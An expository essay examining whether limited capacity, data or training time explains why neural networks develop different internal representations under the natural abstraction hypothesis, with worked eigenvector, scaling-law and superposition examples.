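# Bounded capacity and partial learning as explanations for divergent representations under the natural abstraction hypothesis

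## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims about limited learners

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world has compact summaries that are useful for almost any prediction, and a wide variety of learners end up using approximately the same ones as concepts. A learner here is any system that forms internal representations from data, such as a person, an animal, or an artificial neural network. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gave the hypothesis its usual form in 2021. Much of the interest in it comes from that field, because people would find an AI system easier to understand and instruct if it shared their concepts of things like trees and water bottles.

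Suppose two neural networks, one with ten million parameters and the other with a billion, learn from the same photographs but represent them differently. This looks like evidence against the hypothesis. A defender may answer that the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn everything the larger one did, so it acquired only part of a shared set of concepts, and that nobody should have expected more. This answer is reasonable, but every learner has some limit, so a defender could give it for any difference. Which differences it can explain depends on what the hypothesis's proponents originally claimed about limited learners.

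### Abstraction, representation and divergence

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most of its detail and keeps what is needed for certain predictions. Wentworth's usual example is a gear in a gearbox. The gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's rotation. The motion of a single atom has no predictable effect on the neighbouring gear, because noise in the material between them wipes out its influence.

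In symbols, let X be the full state of the gear, Y the state of something at a distance from it, and f(X) a summary of X. The summary loses nothing that matters for Y if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who knows only the summary predicts Y as well as someone who knows the position of every atom. The saving can be enormous. In a podcast interview of 2022, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth counts six numbers for the position and orientation of a water bottle, and a few more for its lid, against something like a mole of particles.

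An abstraction is natural if the structure of the environment makes it useful to many different learners. This happens when the same summary works for many different Ys. The rotation of the gear affects the next gear, the axle and the machine that the axle drives, so learners with quite different purposes have a reason to track it.

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which turns the list it receives into a new one. The numbers that a layer puts out for a given input, called its activations, are the network's representation of that input at that layer. A network represents the speed of a gear if an observer can recover the speed from the activations, and it matters a lot how easily the observer can do so. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long analysis of Wentworth's work in March 2023, illustrate this with a one-way permutation,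 a function whose output determines its input exactly but which nobody can feasibly run backwards. The output contains all the information about the input in the information-theoretic sense, but nobody can use it in practice to recover the input. Wentworth had framed his theorems in information-theoretic terms, which do not distinguish information that a learner can use from information that it cannot feasibly extract. He fully accepted the criticism.

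In the interview, Wentworth describes a system that could perform optimally without any recognisable concept of a gear. It encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, with "total noise in the middle". He therefore expects natural abstractions to come from pressure towards strategies that still work when the data change slightly, not from optimal performance alone. He adds that if the hypothesis is true, people with the right mathematics should be able to find representations of natural abstractions inside neural networks.

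A divergence is a measured difference between the internal representations of two learners. The units of two networks have no shared order, so researchers cannot compare the activations number by number. Instead, they usually use a method that scores how similarly the two networks represent the same inputs (their representational similarity). If the score is low, one network may lack a concept that the other has, or both may have the concept in forms that the method fails to match. The defender in the opening example assumes that something is missing, but a low score alone is not enough to show this.

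### The statement of 2021

Wentworth's April 2021 statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the forum LessWrong uses as the definition on its *Natural Abstraction* index page, has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be summarized in far fewer dimensions than the system has. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries". Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical. He hoped to prove theorems about convergence, but expected to need experiments to find out which ones to prove.

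The convergence part of the hypothesis covers limited learners, and Wentworth qualified it in two ways. "Approximately" allows two learners to have slightly different concepts of a tree and still count as agreeing. "A wide variety" is weaker than "all" and does not specify which learners are included. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked which agents Wentworth had in mind, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet cover the question. These qualifications are easily lost in summaries. Callum McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a December 2021 summary, has the same three parts and keeps "wide variety", but omits "approximately" from convergence.

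Neither hedge quite covers the small network of the opening example. If that network has no trace of some concept, it does not have even an approximate version of it. Excluding the network from the "wide variety" would make the hypothesis less useful for AI alignment, because ordinary neural networks are among the learners it most needs to cover. A defender of the hypothesis therefore has to claim separately that learners may acquire different portions of what there is to learn.

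### Subsets of a common stock

Chan, Lang and Jenner made that claim explicit. They split the idea that most learners use similar abstractions into four claims, numbered 1a to 1d.

Claim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same relatively small set of abstractions. Any learner is much smaller than the universe, so it has to discard most of the available information. One learner may track a gear's angle and velocity, another its mass and a third its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. The claim would be false if people thought of a computer chip as a logical circuit while other systems summarised it in ways no person would recognise.

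This subset claim is weaker than it sounds, because it implies nothing about how much any two learners share. If the stock held 1,000 abstractions and each learner acquired 100 of them at random, two learners would share about 10 on average. They would look very different by most measures, but both would satisfy claim 1a. The claim does rule out abstractions from outside the stock, so it also rules out a world in which every new learner uses an entirely new set of concepts.

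Claim 1b is that the space of abstractions in use is roughly discrete. In the gear example, let ω be the gear's rotational velocity and T its temperature. A learner could track ω and T separately, but it could also track only the combined quantity ω^α · T^β for some fixed numbers α and β. These numbers can vary smoothly, so there is a continuous family of such combinations, each keeping slightly different information. Under the discreteness claim, learners use velocity and temperature themselves rather than these combinations. Chan, Lang and Jenner expect some ambiguity, because learners with different values and environments may do best with slightly different abstractions, but it should be small enough that natural abstractions remain distinct from one another.

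The subset claim depends on abstractions being discrete. If learners could settle anywhere along a continuum, it would be unclear what it means for a small network to learn only some abstractions. Wentworth's main argument for discreteness is about how children learn words. A picture made of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms. A rule for recognising apples gives a yes or a no for each form, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A child would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures to find the right rule by elimination, but babies need only one or two. Something must narrow the choice beforehand, and a sparse set of candidate concepts would do it. This is good evidence that children begin with strong expectations about what words can mean. It is much weaker evidence that those expectations come from the structure of the world rather than from shared human biology, and they would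 carry over to neural networks only if they came from the structure of the world.

Claim 1c concerns which abstractions a learner could acquire, regardless of which it has acquired so far. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but could learn the concept later in life from a few examples. Chan, Lang and Jenner extend this to general-purpose systems, claiming that people and sufficiently general AI systems can, in principle, learn all the natural abstractions, even if each has so far needed only some. A gap in what a general learner knows should then normally close once the learner has had the relevant experience. If claim 1c were false, the subsets might hardly overlap, and an advanced AI system might think in natural abstractions that no person could grasp.

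Claim 1d is that both humans and machine-learning models use natural abstractions. It does not imply that people already use every natural abstraction. They would learn a missing one when they encountered the thing it describes, "unless it is too complex for our brain". Chan, Lang and Jenner add a similar caveat to claim 1c, granting that larger systems may track the world in more detail than human cognition can handle.

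These exceptions bring capacity into the hypothesis. Capacity is whatever limits how much a learner can represent or learn, including the number of parameters, the width of the layers, memory, the amount of data and the length of training. The person who has never seen snow lacks data. The brain in claim 1d lacks something like memory or processing power, and the network with ten million parameters has, on the defender's account, too few parameters. More experience would help only the person. Chan, Lang and Jenner give no measure of when an abstraction is too complex for a given learner, so a defender can always infer that it is too complex from the learner's failure to learn it.

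### Whether the allowance came before the tests

Wentworth allowed from the start that a mind might learn only some abstractions, and the record does not suggest that he added this exception after an experiment went against his hypothesis. In the plan that accompanied his statement of April 2021, he already wanted theorems about "which cognitive systems will learn which abstractions in which environments", a question with little point if every system learns them all. In the discussion below the statement, a reader objected that concepts such as justice probably depend on human evolution and culture as well as on the thing they describe. Wentworth replied that a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would never use the concept of snow, and that his claim "does not mean that all minds use all abstractions". He told another reader that an alien who observed the Earth but cared about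 nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees, since indifference works much like a lack of data.

Wentworth suggested in the same exchange that the pattern common to the DNA of many trees may be a natural abstraction, but one too large for anyone to hold in memory. People can still refer to it, reason about it and discover its properties. This complicates the idea of a subset, because a learner may have a concept in the sense of being able to refer to it, yet be unable to hold most of its content in memory.

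So the allowance was a response to objections, made before the project had any experimental results to explain away. Wentworth's September 2021 progress report, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, shows that the planned experiments could not yet begin. For these he had to compute which information about a simulated system remains relevant at a distance, and the direct method is intractable in general because it involves integrals over too many variables. He had hoped to use linear approximations instead, but they failed on chaotic systems, where one cannot tell from a small region which information chaos will destroy. In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner still found no major empirical test, and Wentworth's reply cited only some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits.

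The chronology shows that defenders of the hypothesis did not invent the exception for limited learners after the fact, but it does not rule out that the exception is an excuse. Other researchers had reported since the mid-2010s that networks trained in the same way develop some features they do not share, so divergent representations were already known in 2021. Even an exception stated in advance can accommodate any result if nothing limits when it applies.

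### Which divergences would still be a surprise

Under the subset claim, we should expect large networks to have some concepts that small ones lack. Two other cases would be harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because limited capacity would do little to explain them. In one, a small network relies on a concept that no larger network ever uses. In the other, a general learner with ample capacity and examples repeatedly fails to acquire a concept that similar learners acquire easily.

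*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, offers a rival account of the same facts. It likens shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, convergence is real but may be fragile, and a change in architecture or training can undo it even when both learners have enough capacity. A defender of the stronger hypothesis who attributes every divergence to limited capacity can no longer tell the two views apart. One critic on LessWrong has asked what would count as strong evidence against natural abstractions if examples of systems that have not converged do not. The 2021 and 2023 statements contain no direct answer.

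## How a capacity limit makes learners keep different abstractions

The subset claim allows two learners to draw on one common stock of abstractions and still end up with different ones. Anyone who blames a divergence on limited capacity relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The environment makes a common, relatively small stock of abstractions useful to most learners.
2. Learning each abstraction uses up some capacity.
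3. Some learners have too little capacity for the whole stock.
4. Such a learner keeps the abstractions that most reduce its error.
5. How much an abstraction reduces a learner's error depends on that learner's data and goals.

Learners with limited capacity therefore keep only some of the available abstractions. Two such learners may keep different ones if their data or goals differ, even if they are the same size.

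The argument is valid, but it assumes that learners select from a common stock of abstractions. Networks would also diverge if each invented its own features, so showing that limited capacity could explain a divergence removes an objection to the hypothesis but is not evidence for it. The argument also idealises learners by assuming that they keep whichever abstractions most reduce their error. Training adjusts a network in small steps and may end with a selection that is good but not the best.

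### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The following example adapts one from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. A learner receives the name of a living thing and has to produce its properties. All four things grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. In addition, the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Each item thus has three properties, and counting how many each pair has in common gives this matrix:

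| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An eigenvector of the matrix is a pattern of numbers over the four items that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. This matrix has four:

| Pattern | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
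| What all four share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Animal or plant | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For the animal/plant pattern, for example, the canary's row gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, which is three times the canary's entry of 1. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the data its pattern accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to 12, the number of true statements such as "a canary flies".

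These four patterns represent the shared pool of abstractions, and each takes up one dimension of the learner's internal representation. A linear learner, which can only scale and add numbers, minimizes its squared error by keeping the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The error is then the sum of the eigenvalues of the patterns it leaves out.

With two dimensions, the learner keeps what all four items share and the animal/plant split, which account for 10 of the 12 units. It represents canaries and salmon as things that move but doesn't distinguish between them, so it gives each a value of one half for flying and one half for swimming. Every item has two errors of one half, so the squared errors sum to 4 × 2 × ¼ = 2, which accounts for the two missing units.

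With three dimensions there is room for one more pattern, and two candidates are equally good. A slight difference in the data is enough to decide between them. If animals make up 55 per cent of the examples and plants 45 per cent, weighting the matrix by these frequencies raises the eigenvalue of canary/salmon to 1.1 and lowers that of oak/rose to 0.9. The learner then keeps canary/salmon. A second learner with the opposite mixture keeps oak/rose. The two broad patterns hardly change, with eigenvalues of about 7.05 and 2.95. (If the frequencies were exactly equal, any blend of the two fine distinctions would do just as well.)

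A difference in goals can have the same effect. If errors about bark and petals count 10 per cent more than other errors, the eigenvalue of oak/rose rises to 1.1 even if the examples stay the same.

With four dimensions, every learner can reproduce all the properties and has the same four patterns, whatever mixture it saw. Enough capacity therefore removes one cause of divergence, but representations can still differ for other reasons, such as the size of the initial weights. Saxe and colleagues show that two linear networks starting from small random weights end up with nearly identical representational similarity between items, while two starting from large random weights may not, even when both give the same answers.

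### Nested and overlapping subsets

In the example, both three-dimensional learners have every pattern that the two-dimensional learner has, and the four-dimensional learner has every pattern that they have, so these subsets are nested. The two three-dimensional learners have overlapping subsets. They share two patterns, and each has one that the other lacks.

When learners have the same data and goals and differ only in capacity, we should expect the lower-capacity learner's abstractions to be a subset of the higher-capacity learner's, because both rank abstractions in the same order and the higher-capacity learner gets further down the list. Their abstractions are likely to overlap only partly when their data or goals differ, or when several abstractions are about equally useful and chance can decide which ones each learner keeps.

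The abstractions a learner keeps depend on the breadth of its data as well as the mixture. Suppose a two-dimensional learner sees only plants. Its matrix has eigenvalues 5, for what plants share, and 1, for the difference between oaks and roses, so two dimensions cover everything in its data. It can tell an oak from a rose, while a larger learner that saw mostly animals may not be able to.

Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, describe this trade-off for representations of fixed capacity. When the training data widen from the animals of one planet to those of many, the representation needs new coarse features and must drop fine ones, such as the difference between whales and dolphins. Narrowing the data has the opposite effect. Their mathematical model assumes this loss of detail, since each step adds one broad feature and deletes the finest one. They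 derive the distribution of features that this process should approach, and in their experiments the deep layers of small networks came closer to it as the data became broader. This result supports the trade-off indirectly, in networks far simpler than current language models.

Nesting also depends on how much capacity each abstraction takes up. Suppose abstraction A takes up two units of capacity and reduces error by 4, while B and C take up one unit each and reduce it by 2 and 1. A learner with one unit keeps B. A learner with two units does best to keep A, so it lacks B, which the smaller learner has. A learner with three units keeps both A and B. So it is not very surprising if a small network has a concept that a particular larger network lacks, as long as some even larger networks with the same data and goals have it.

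### Four limits with four remedies

Suppose a network does not separate oak from rose. There are at least four possible reasons:

- It has too few dimensions, and only a larger network would acquire the distinction.
- It has the room but has seen too few plants, and needs more examples of them.
- It has the room and the examples, but its training stopped early, and it needs only to continue.
- Its task never penalises it for confusing bark with petals. More parameters, data and training would then change nothing until the task changed.

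In the last case, a learner lacks an abstraction because it doesn't need it, which is not a limit on capacity. Wentworth's alien who cares about nothing on the Earth's surface, for example, has no need for the concept of a tree. A defender who calls a network "limited" predicts which remedy will work only if they also say which limit applied.

In some experiments, the change that corrects a learner's errors does show what limited it. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 300 numbers to write numerals as English words. It made its largest errors on numbers with zeros inside them, such as 3002, for which the examples provided little evidence. They then trained two ten-layer Transformers of the same design, one in the ordinary way and one that also had to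 match the intermediate results of a separate network, built from a hand-written procedure for naming numbers. On numbers with internal zeros, the ordinary network got 61.7 per cent right and the other got 89.0 per cent. Since the two were the same size, the ordinary network must have had room for most of what it failed to learn.

According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills, and how much a larger model helps depends on how much distinct text is available.

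There is even a case in which theory gives the threshold in advance, something that Chan, Lang and Jenner's exception for abstractions too complex for a learner does not do. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K_o objects with K_f characteristic features, in an environment of N_o objects and N_f features. A characteristic feature occurs in a member of the category with probability p, and the background probability of a feature is q. The coherence of the category is

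C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, a deep linear network does not learn the category at all. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 objects with 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 objects with 30 features has a coherence of only about 0.71, but doubling all four counts would raise that to 1.42. The formula does not include the network's width, so a defender of the hypothesis would be wrong to blame this failure on a small network. The result covers only linear networks and separate categories, but it provides a testable explanation based on limited data.

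### Coarse distinctions before fine ones

A lack of training time has the same effect as a lack of size if networks learn the most useful abstractions first. Saxe and colleagues proved that deep linear networks do so under certain conditions. They studied a network with one hidden layer between input and output, starting from small random weights. The network learns each pattern separately. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data (its singular value, which in the example is the square root of the eigenvalue), ε the small strength it has in the network at the start, and τ a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples, the network learns the pattern almost completely in the time

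t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The network therefore learns strong patterns first. In the example, the strengths are about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. With a starting strength of one millionth, the network is halfway to learning what all items share after about 2.8τ, the animal/plant split after 4.1τ and both fine distinctions after 6.9τ. If training stops at 5τ, it has learned about 95 per cent of the animal/plant split and 2 per cent of the canary/salmon and oak/rose distinctions. It then looks like a network with only two dimensions, but with longer training it would learn the fine distinctions.

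In hierarchical data, broad distinctions are generally stronger than narrow ones, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues suggest this may explain why children acquire categories in a similar order. But they also found that a middle level such as "bird" can become stronger than "animal" if the members of different groups are sufficiently unlike each other, and that some features, such as male and female, cut across the hierarchy.

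Depth also affects what a network has learned when training stops early. In a linear network without a hidden layer, all the patterns reach half their final strength at practically the same time, so stopping early leaves a weak version of every distinction rather than a subset of them. The subset claim therefore doesn't obviously apply to such a network.

The theory assumed that the inputs were roughly uncorrelated, so that only the relation between inputs and outputs affected the order of learning. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) dropped this assumption for a small case with two concepts, shape and colour. In its linear network, the initial growth rate of a pattern is proportional to the pattern's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. Two networks with the same task may therefore learn in different orders because their raw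 inputs differ. In networks with the common ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, the relation between concept directions depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in the linear theory, so changing the goal may affect these networks less than the four-item example suggests.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a similar account of everything a language model learns. They wanted to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They hypothesized that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks acquire quanta in order of usefulness, and the k-th quantum is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive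 number α. A network with n quanta has the first n in the sequence, and the part of its error that further learning could remove is proportional to n^−α, a smooth curve made up of many sudden gains of decreasing size.

In this model, what networks learn is nested, because every network learns the beginning of the same sequence of quanta and the type of limit determines only how far it gets. If every quantum takes C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about N/C of them. If a network needs m examples of a quantum to learn it, D examples let it learn a number proportional to (D/m)^(1/(α+1)). The number of quanta learned grows with training steps by the same exponent. With α = 0.4, ten times as many parameters give ten times as many quanta, but ten times as much data or training gives only about 5.2 times as many.

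Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, some far more frequent than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of a hundred, was odd or even. Networks with more neurons or more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and usually went from failure to success on a subtask quite abruptly. Michaud and colleagues found noisier results across network sizes than across amounts of data. They suggest that the random starting weights may influence which quanta a network learns. If so, even these networks were not perfectly nested.

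The task was built from discrete units, so success on it shows only that the mechanism can work. The evidence from language was weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, predictions of most words improved at several sizes rather than at just one. This is compatible with quanta if most predictions depend on many of them, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern. Michaud and colleagues called universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and they acknowledged that larger models might learn entirely different things, not just more things. If so, small models would not be learning the first part of a sequence that larger models also follow.

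Researchers have since kept the general idea but changed much of the detail. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the model to explain why language models with a more expressive architecture should improve faster with scale. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the uneven frequencies of the quanta from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, a small or briefly trained network would have some partly formed abstractions, making it harder to say which ones the network lacks. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the original model predicts the effect of more parameters well but usually underestimates the effect of more training steps.

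Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, though they suspected that some depend on others. Minniti and colleagues' largest correction is to the order of learning, which they predict from a ratio, p/κ, instead of from frequency alone. Here p is the share of examples that require a quantum, and κ is the difficulty of learning it given what the network has already learned. Learning x⁸, for example, is much easier for a network that can already square numbers, because it can square three times in a row. A network can learn a quantum that 1 per cent of examples require before one that 10 per cent require, if the more common one is over ten times as hard to learn.

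Some quanta can also be learned only after others, so there is no single order that every network must follow. In one experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of logical tasks in which the answer to the "child" task combined the answer to the "parent" task with something new. When the child task appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, the networks learned the parent first. When it appeared five times as often, they learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent. If training stopped early, a network from each condition would have learned different but overlapping subsets of the quanta, although the tasks were the same. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested the framework on natural language.

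### How similar the order is in language models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, directly measured the order in which language models learn skills. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. They recorded when each model first passed 80 per cent accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural, or translating a word and then reversing its letters. For every pair of models they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average over 45 pairs was 0.81, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Two models of the same size, one trained largely on code and the other on ordinary text, had a correlation of 0.87.

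This is good evidence that limited language models have largely nested sets of skills, even when their data differ. If two models have each learned half the tasks, and the orders in which they learn tasks vary together like two normally distributed quantities, a rank correlation of 0.81 means that each has about 81 per cent of the other's skills. A correlation of 0.64 means about 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The lowest correlation was between a model with 13 billion parameters and one with 410 million from another family, which also differed in training data.

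The dependence of complex skills on simple ones was looser. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its component tasks. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. Agreement between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues defined success relative to each model's own best score. They think this is because a weak model can get close to its own best score early on without being good at the task.

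All these figures measure what the models can do, but the subset claim is about how they represent the world. Two models might learn to form plurals at the same point in training but use different internal features to do it. Liu and colleagues found that tasks with similar internal representations improve at similar times, but they compared tasks within each model and did not compare representations across models.

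## Missing, merged, blended and rival abstractions

Two learners can represent the same inputs differently in at least four ways. Suppose that one learner tracks both the rotational velocity of a gear, ω, and its temperature, T. A second learner could diverge from it in any of these ways:

| Kind of divergence | What the second learner tracks |
|---|---|
| Missing abstraction | Velocity, but not temperature |
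| Merged abstraction | Temperature, and whether the gear turns slowly or fast |
| Blended abstraction | Only the product ωT |
| Rival abstraction | How much metal is moving in each half of the gearbox, whichever gear it belongs to |

A merged abstraction is a coarser version of the other learner's. For example, the two-dimensional learner separated animals from plants but not canaries from salmon. A blended abstraction mixes two quantities so that neither can be recovered. The product ωT is 3,000 both for a gear that turns at 10 radians per second at 300 kelvin and for one that turns at 7.5 radians per second at 400 kelvin, so the second learner can't tell these gears apart. The first learner could still compute the blend from what it tracks, but it couldn't compute a rival abstraction, because the rival's categories cut across its own.

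Whether something counts as a blend depends on which quantities we treat as basic. If we started with ωT and T, ω would be the blend, since it is ωT divided by T. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, we can choose between them by asking what each quantity helps predict. The velocity ω predicts what the next gear will do and the temperature T predicts how warm the oil will get, but few predictions require only their product. Some products are useful in their own right, such as momentum, which is mass times velocity. Physicists treat momentum as a basic quantity because collisions conserve its total.

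### What the subset and discreteness claims allow

The subset claim permits missing abstractions by definition. It also permits merged ones, as long as the coarser abstraction is also in the shared set. Wentworth took this view in the 2021 discussion of his hypothesis, saying that people may have more or less fine-grained concepts of snow, but the finer ones are still unambiguous.

Including coarse versions of abstractions makes the stock larger. The increase is small in a tidy hierarchy, where eight species need only seven broader categories: four pairs, two groups of four, and the full set. If any group of two or more species could count as a category, there would be 247. So the subset claim is informative only if limited learners merge things in a few fixed ways. A small network that grouped canaries with oaks and salmon with roses would count against the claim, even though its categories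 were merely coarse.

The discreteness claim excludes a continuous range of blended abstractions, such as every quantity of the form ω^α·T^β, which would make the stock of abstractions infinite. It allows an isolated blend such as momentum, so finding one learner with one blend would not refute it. A gradual shift in learners' blends as their data or goals change would be strong evidence against it.

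A reader raised nearly this objection with Wentworth in 2021. The reader imagined transmitting a picture of a dog using only 100 colours, chosen to minimise squared error, and suggested that concepts should likewise vary smoothly with a learner's values, algorithm, training environment and senses. Wentworth answered with a diagram of points that form six clusters, in two rows of three. Different clustering algorithms will disagree slightly about the edges of each cluster, but they will find the six clusters, the two rows, the three columns, or perhaps one big cluster if the algorithm is poor. He would not expect a whole range of clusterings between "all six separate" and "one big cluster".

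A small calculation supports him. Suppose that the clusters are tight and equally large, with one unit between neighbours in both directions. A learner has room for two categories and replaces every point with the average of its category. If horizontal and vertical errors count equally, the best division separates one outer column from the other two, which reduces the average squared error by 0.5. Separating the rows would reduce it by only 0.25. If vertical errors count for more, the best division stays the same until they count twice as much as horizontal ones, then switches to separating the rows. No compromise between the two divisions beats both of them at any weighting.

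### A summary that shifts with the learner's goals

Another reader in the same discussion asked what happens when even the low-dimensional summary of a system is too large for the learner. The best lossy compression of data, unlike the best lossless compression, depends on what the data will be used for, because some information must be discarded. The reader conjectured that values matter most in this situation and that concepts may be less unique. A learner that lacks the capacity for all the shared abstractions is in this situation.

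The following example shows how the objection works. Let x and y be independent quantities, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner can keep only one linear summary of them,

s = x cos θ + y sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the summary and x. It must use s to predict x, y and their sum, and these three squared errors count with weights a, b and 1. Its expected error is

E(θ) = a sin²θ + b cos²θ + 1 − sin 2θ,

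which is smallest when tan 2θ = 2/(a − b). With b = 1, three learners that differ only in how much they care about x get these results:

| Weight on x (a) | Best angle from x | Error at the best angle | Error if the learner keeps x alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0° | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 31.7° | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 16.8° | 1.70 | 2.00 |

The best summary changes smoothly with the weight a and never equals x at any finite a. At 45 degrees it is proportional to x + y, one of the three things the learner has to predict, so a defender of the hypothesis might call that summary natural. The summaries at 31.7 and 16.8 degrees match none of the three. The learners also couldn't use each other's summaries without increasing their error. If the learner with a = 4 used the 45-degree summary, its error would rise from 1.70 to 2.50, which is worse than keeping x alone.

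This is the gear example in another form. The logarithm of ω^α·T^β is α log ω + β log T, a weighted sum of two quantities. If log ω and log T vary independently and by equal amounts, the three learners track ωT, ωT^0.62 and ωT^0.30. All three belong to the continuous family that the discreteness claim rules out.

With two dimensions, every learner can keep both x and y, so the disagreement vanishes. The error is zero whatever the weights, and each learner could work out the others' summaries from its own. The blends therefore come from a lack of capacity, as a defender would say, but they are not subsets of x and y.

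The blends depend on the learners having to predict the sum. Without that task, the best single summary would be x when a is greater than b and y when a is smaller, with a sudden switch between them. In the four-item example, too, a blend did as well as a pure distinction only at an exact tie. Blends become the best choice when something links the two quantities, such as a task that depends on both or a correlation between them. Neither kind of link is unusual; the wear on a bearing, for example, depends on both its speed and its temperature.

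### Clustered data and nonlinear codes

A defender can object that x and y vary smoothly, whereas the things people have words for come in clusters. There are many trees and many bushes but relatively few things halfway between. This objection helps only if the learner sorts things into categories. The error of a linear summary depends only on variances and correlations, so the linear learner described above would blend the horizontal and vertical positions of Wentworth's six clusters just as smoothly as it blends x and y. The objection therefore works better for concepts like "tree" than for quantities like speed and temperature, which don't come in clusters.

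The defender can also object to the restriction to linear summaries. A single number can store two others if the learner interleaves their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572. But this code is fragile. If the first number rises from 0.39 to 0.40 while the second stays at 0.52, the code jumps from 0.3592 to 0.4502, and a little noise in the stored number ruins the later digits. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to come from pressure towards strategies that survive small changes, so he cannot easily rely on such a code.

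Allowing any code but limiting the number of bits doesn't help either. For normally distributed x and y, reverse water-filling, a standard result in information theory, gives the best code. With a = 2, a learner with up to about 0.7 bits per observation should use them all to record the 31.7-degree blend. Beyond that, it should also start to record the perpendicular direction. Additional bits then let it recover x and y more and more precisely, so the disagreement fades gradually.

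Nonlinear codes do much better when the quantities are usually zero. The evidence for this comes from work on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Superposition

The standard demonstration is now four years old. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it on the other side. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's floppy ear. In these experiments it was just a number, which was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise lay between 0 and 1. The network computed

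h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x is the list of features, h the contents of the narrow layer, x′ the reconstruction, W a matrix with one column for each feature, and b an adjustable offset. Errors on more important features counted for more.

The network could drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or store it in a direction that overlapped with others. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were hardly ever zero kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but this adds little error if they are rarely active together, and the ReLU function removes some of the interference.

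These results give the defender some support. A network with two features and one dimension can sensibly keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store them in opposite directions and lose only the cases in which both are active. Elhage and colleagues found that the best option changed abruptly as they varied the importance of the second feature and the sparsity of both, in trained networks as well as in an exact calculation. A feature that is usually zero can therefore remain separate even when the layer has no spare dimension for it.

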